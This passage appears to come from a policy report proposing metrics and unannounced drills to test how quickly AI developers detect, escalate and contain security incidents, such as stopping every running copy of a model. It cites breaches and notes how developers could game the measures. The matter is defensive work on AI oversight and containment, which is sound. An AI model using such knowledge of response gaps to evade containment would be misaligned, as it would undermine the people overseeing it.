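| Time to reach someone with authority | From the first person who sees a warning to the first who can stop the system | At least eight days for the message board that OpenAI's on-call staff found |
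| Time to contain | From detection until the last affected copy stops, confirmed by records | Nine days for the models in the Hugging Face breach |
| Right person reached | Whether someone at the victim able to act has confirmed receipt, and when | Nearly 36 hours before security staff at Services Australia saw OpenAI's email |
| Cost to legitimate users | Hours of lost service, and the number of essential users without a backup | Nearly three weeks without general access to Fable 5, after a government order |

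The start and end of each period need exact definitions. The Hugging Face breach, for example, had several possible dates of containment. A message should count as delivered only when the right person replies, because an email can arrive within seconds in a mailbox nobody checks.

Some measures also need to be checked against a second one. A developer can detect every incident quickly by setting its alarms to go off constantly, so the tester should also count false alarms. It can contain every incident quickly by shutting down all its services, so the table includes disruption to users.

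Passing a single drill does little to prove that a plan works. A developer whose response would fail one drill in three would still pass three independent drills in a row about 30 per cent of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔), but ten in a row less than 2 per cent of the time. Nobody could stage ten realistic attacks a year, but ten short, unannounced drills are practical. For example, a tester could phone the on-call engineer one night and ask for a list of every running copy of a model, then send a break-in report to the security mailbox the following month.

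Repeating a failed test without notice would show whether the repair had lasted. The regulator could then publish each developer's times and the number of tests it failed, without describing the weakness. The NRC publishes a similar count of failed exercises in its annual report and sends the details to Congress in a separate, restricted document.
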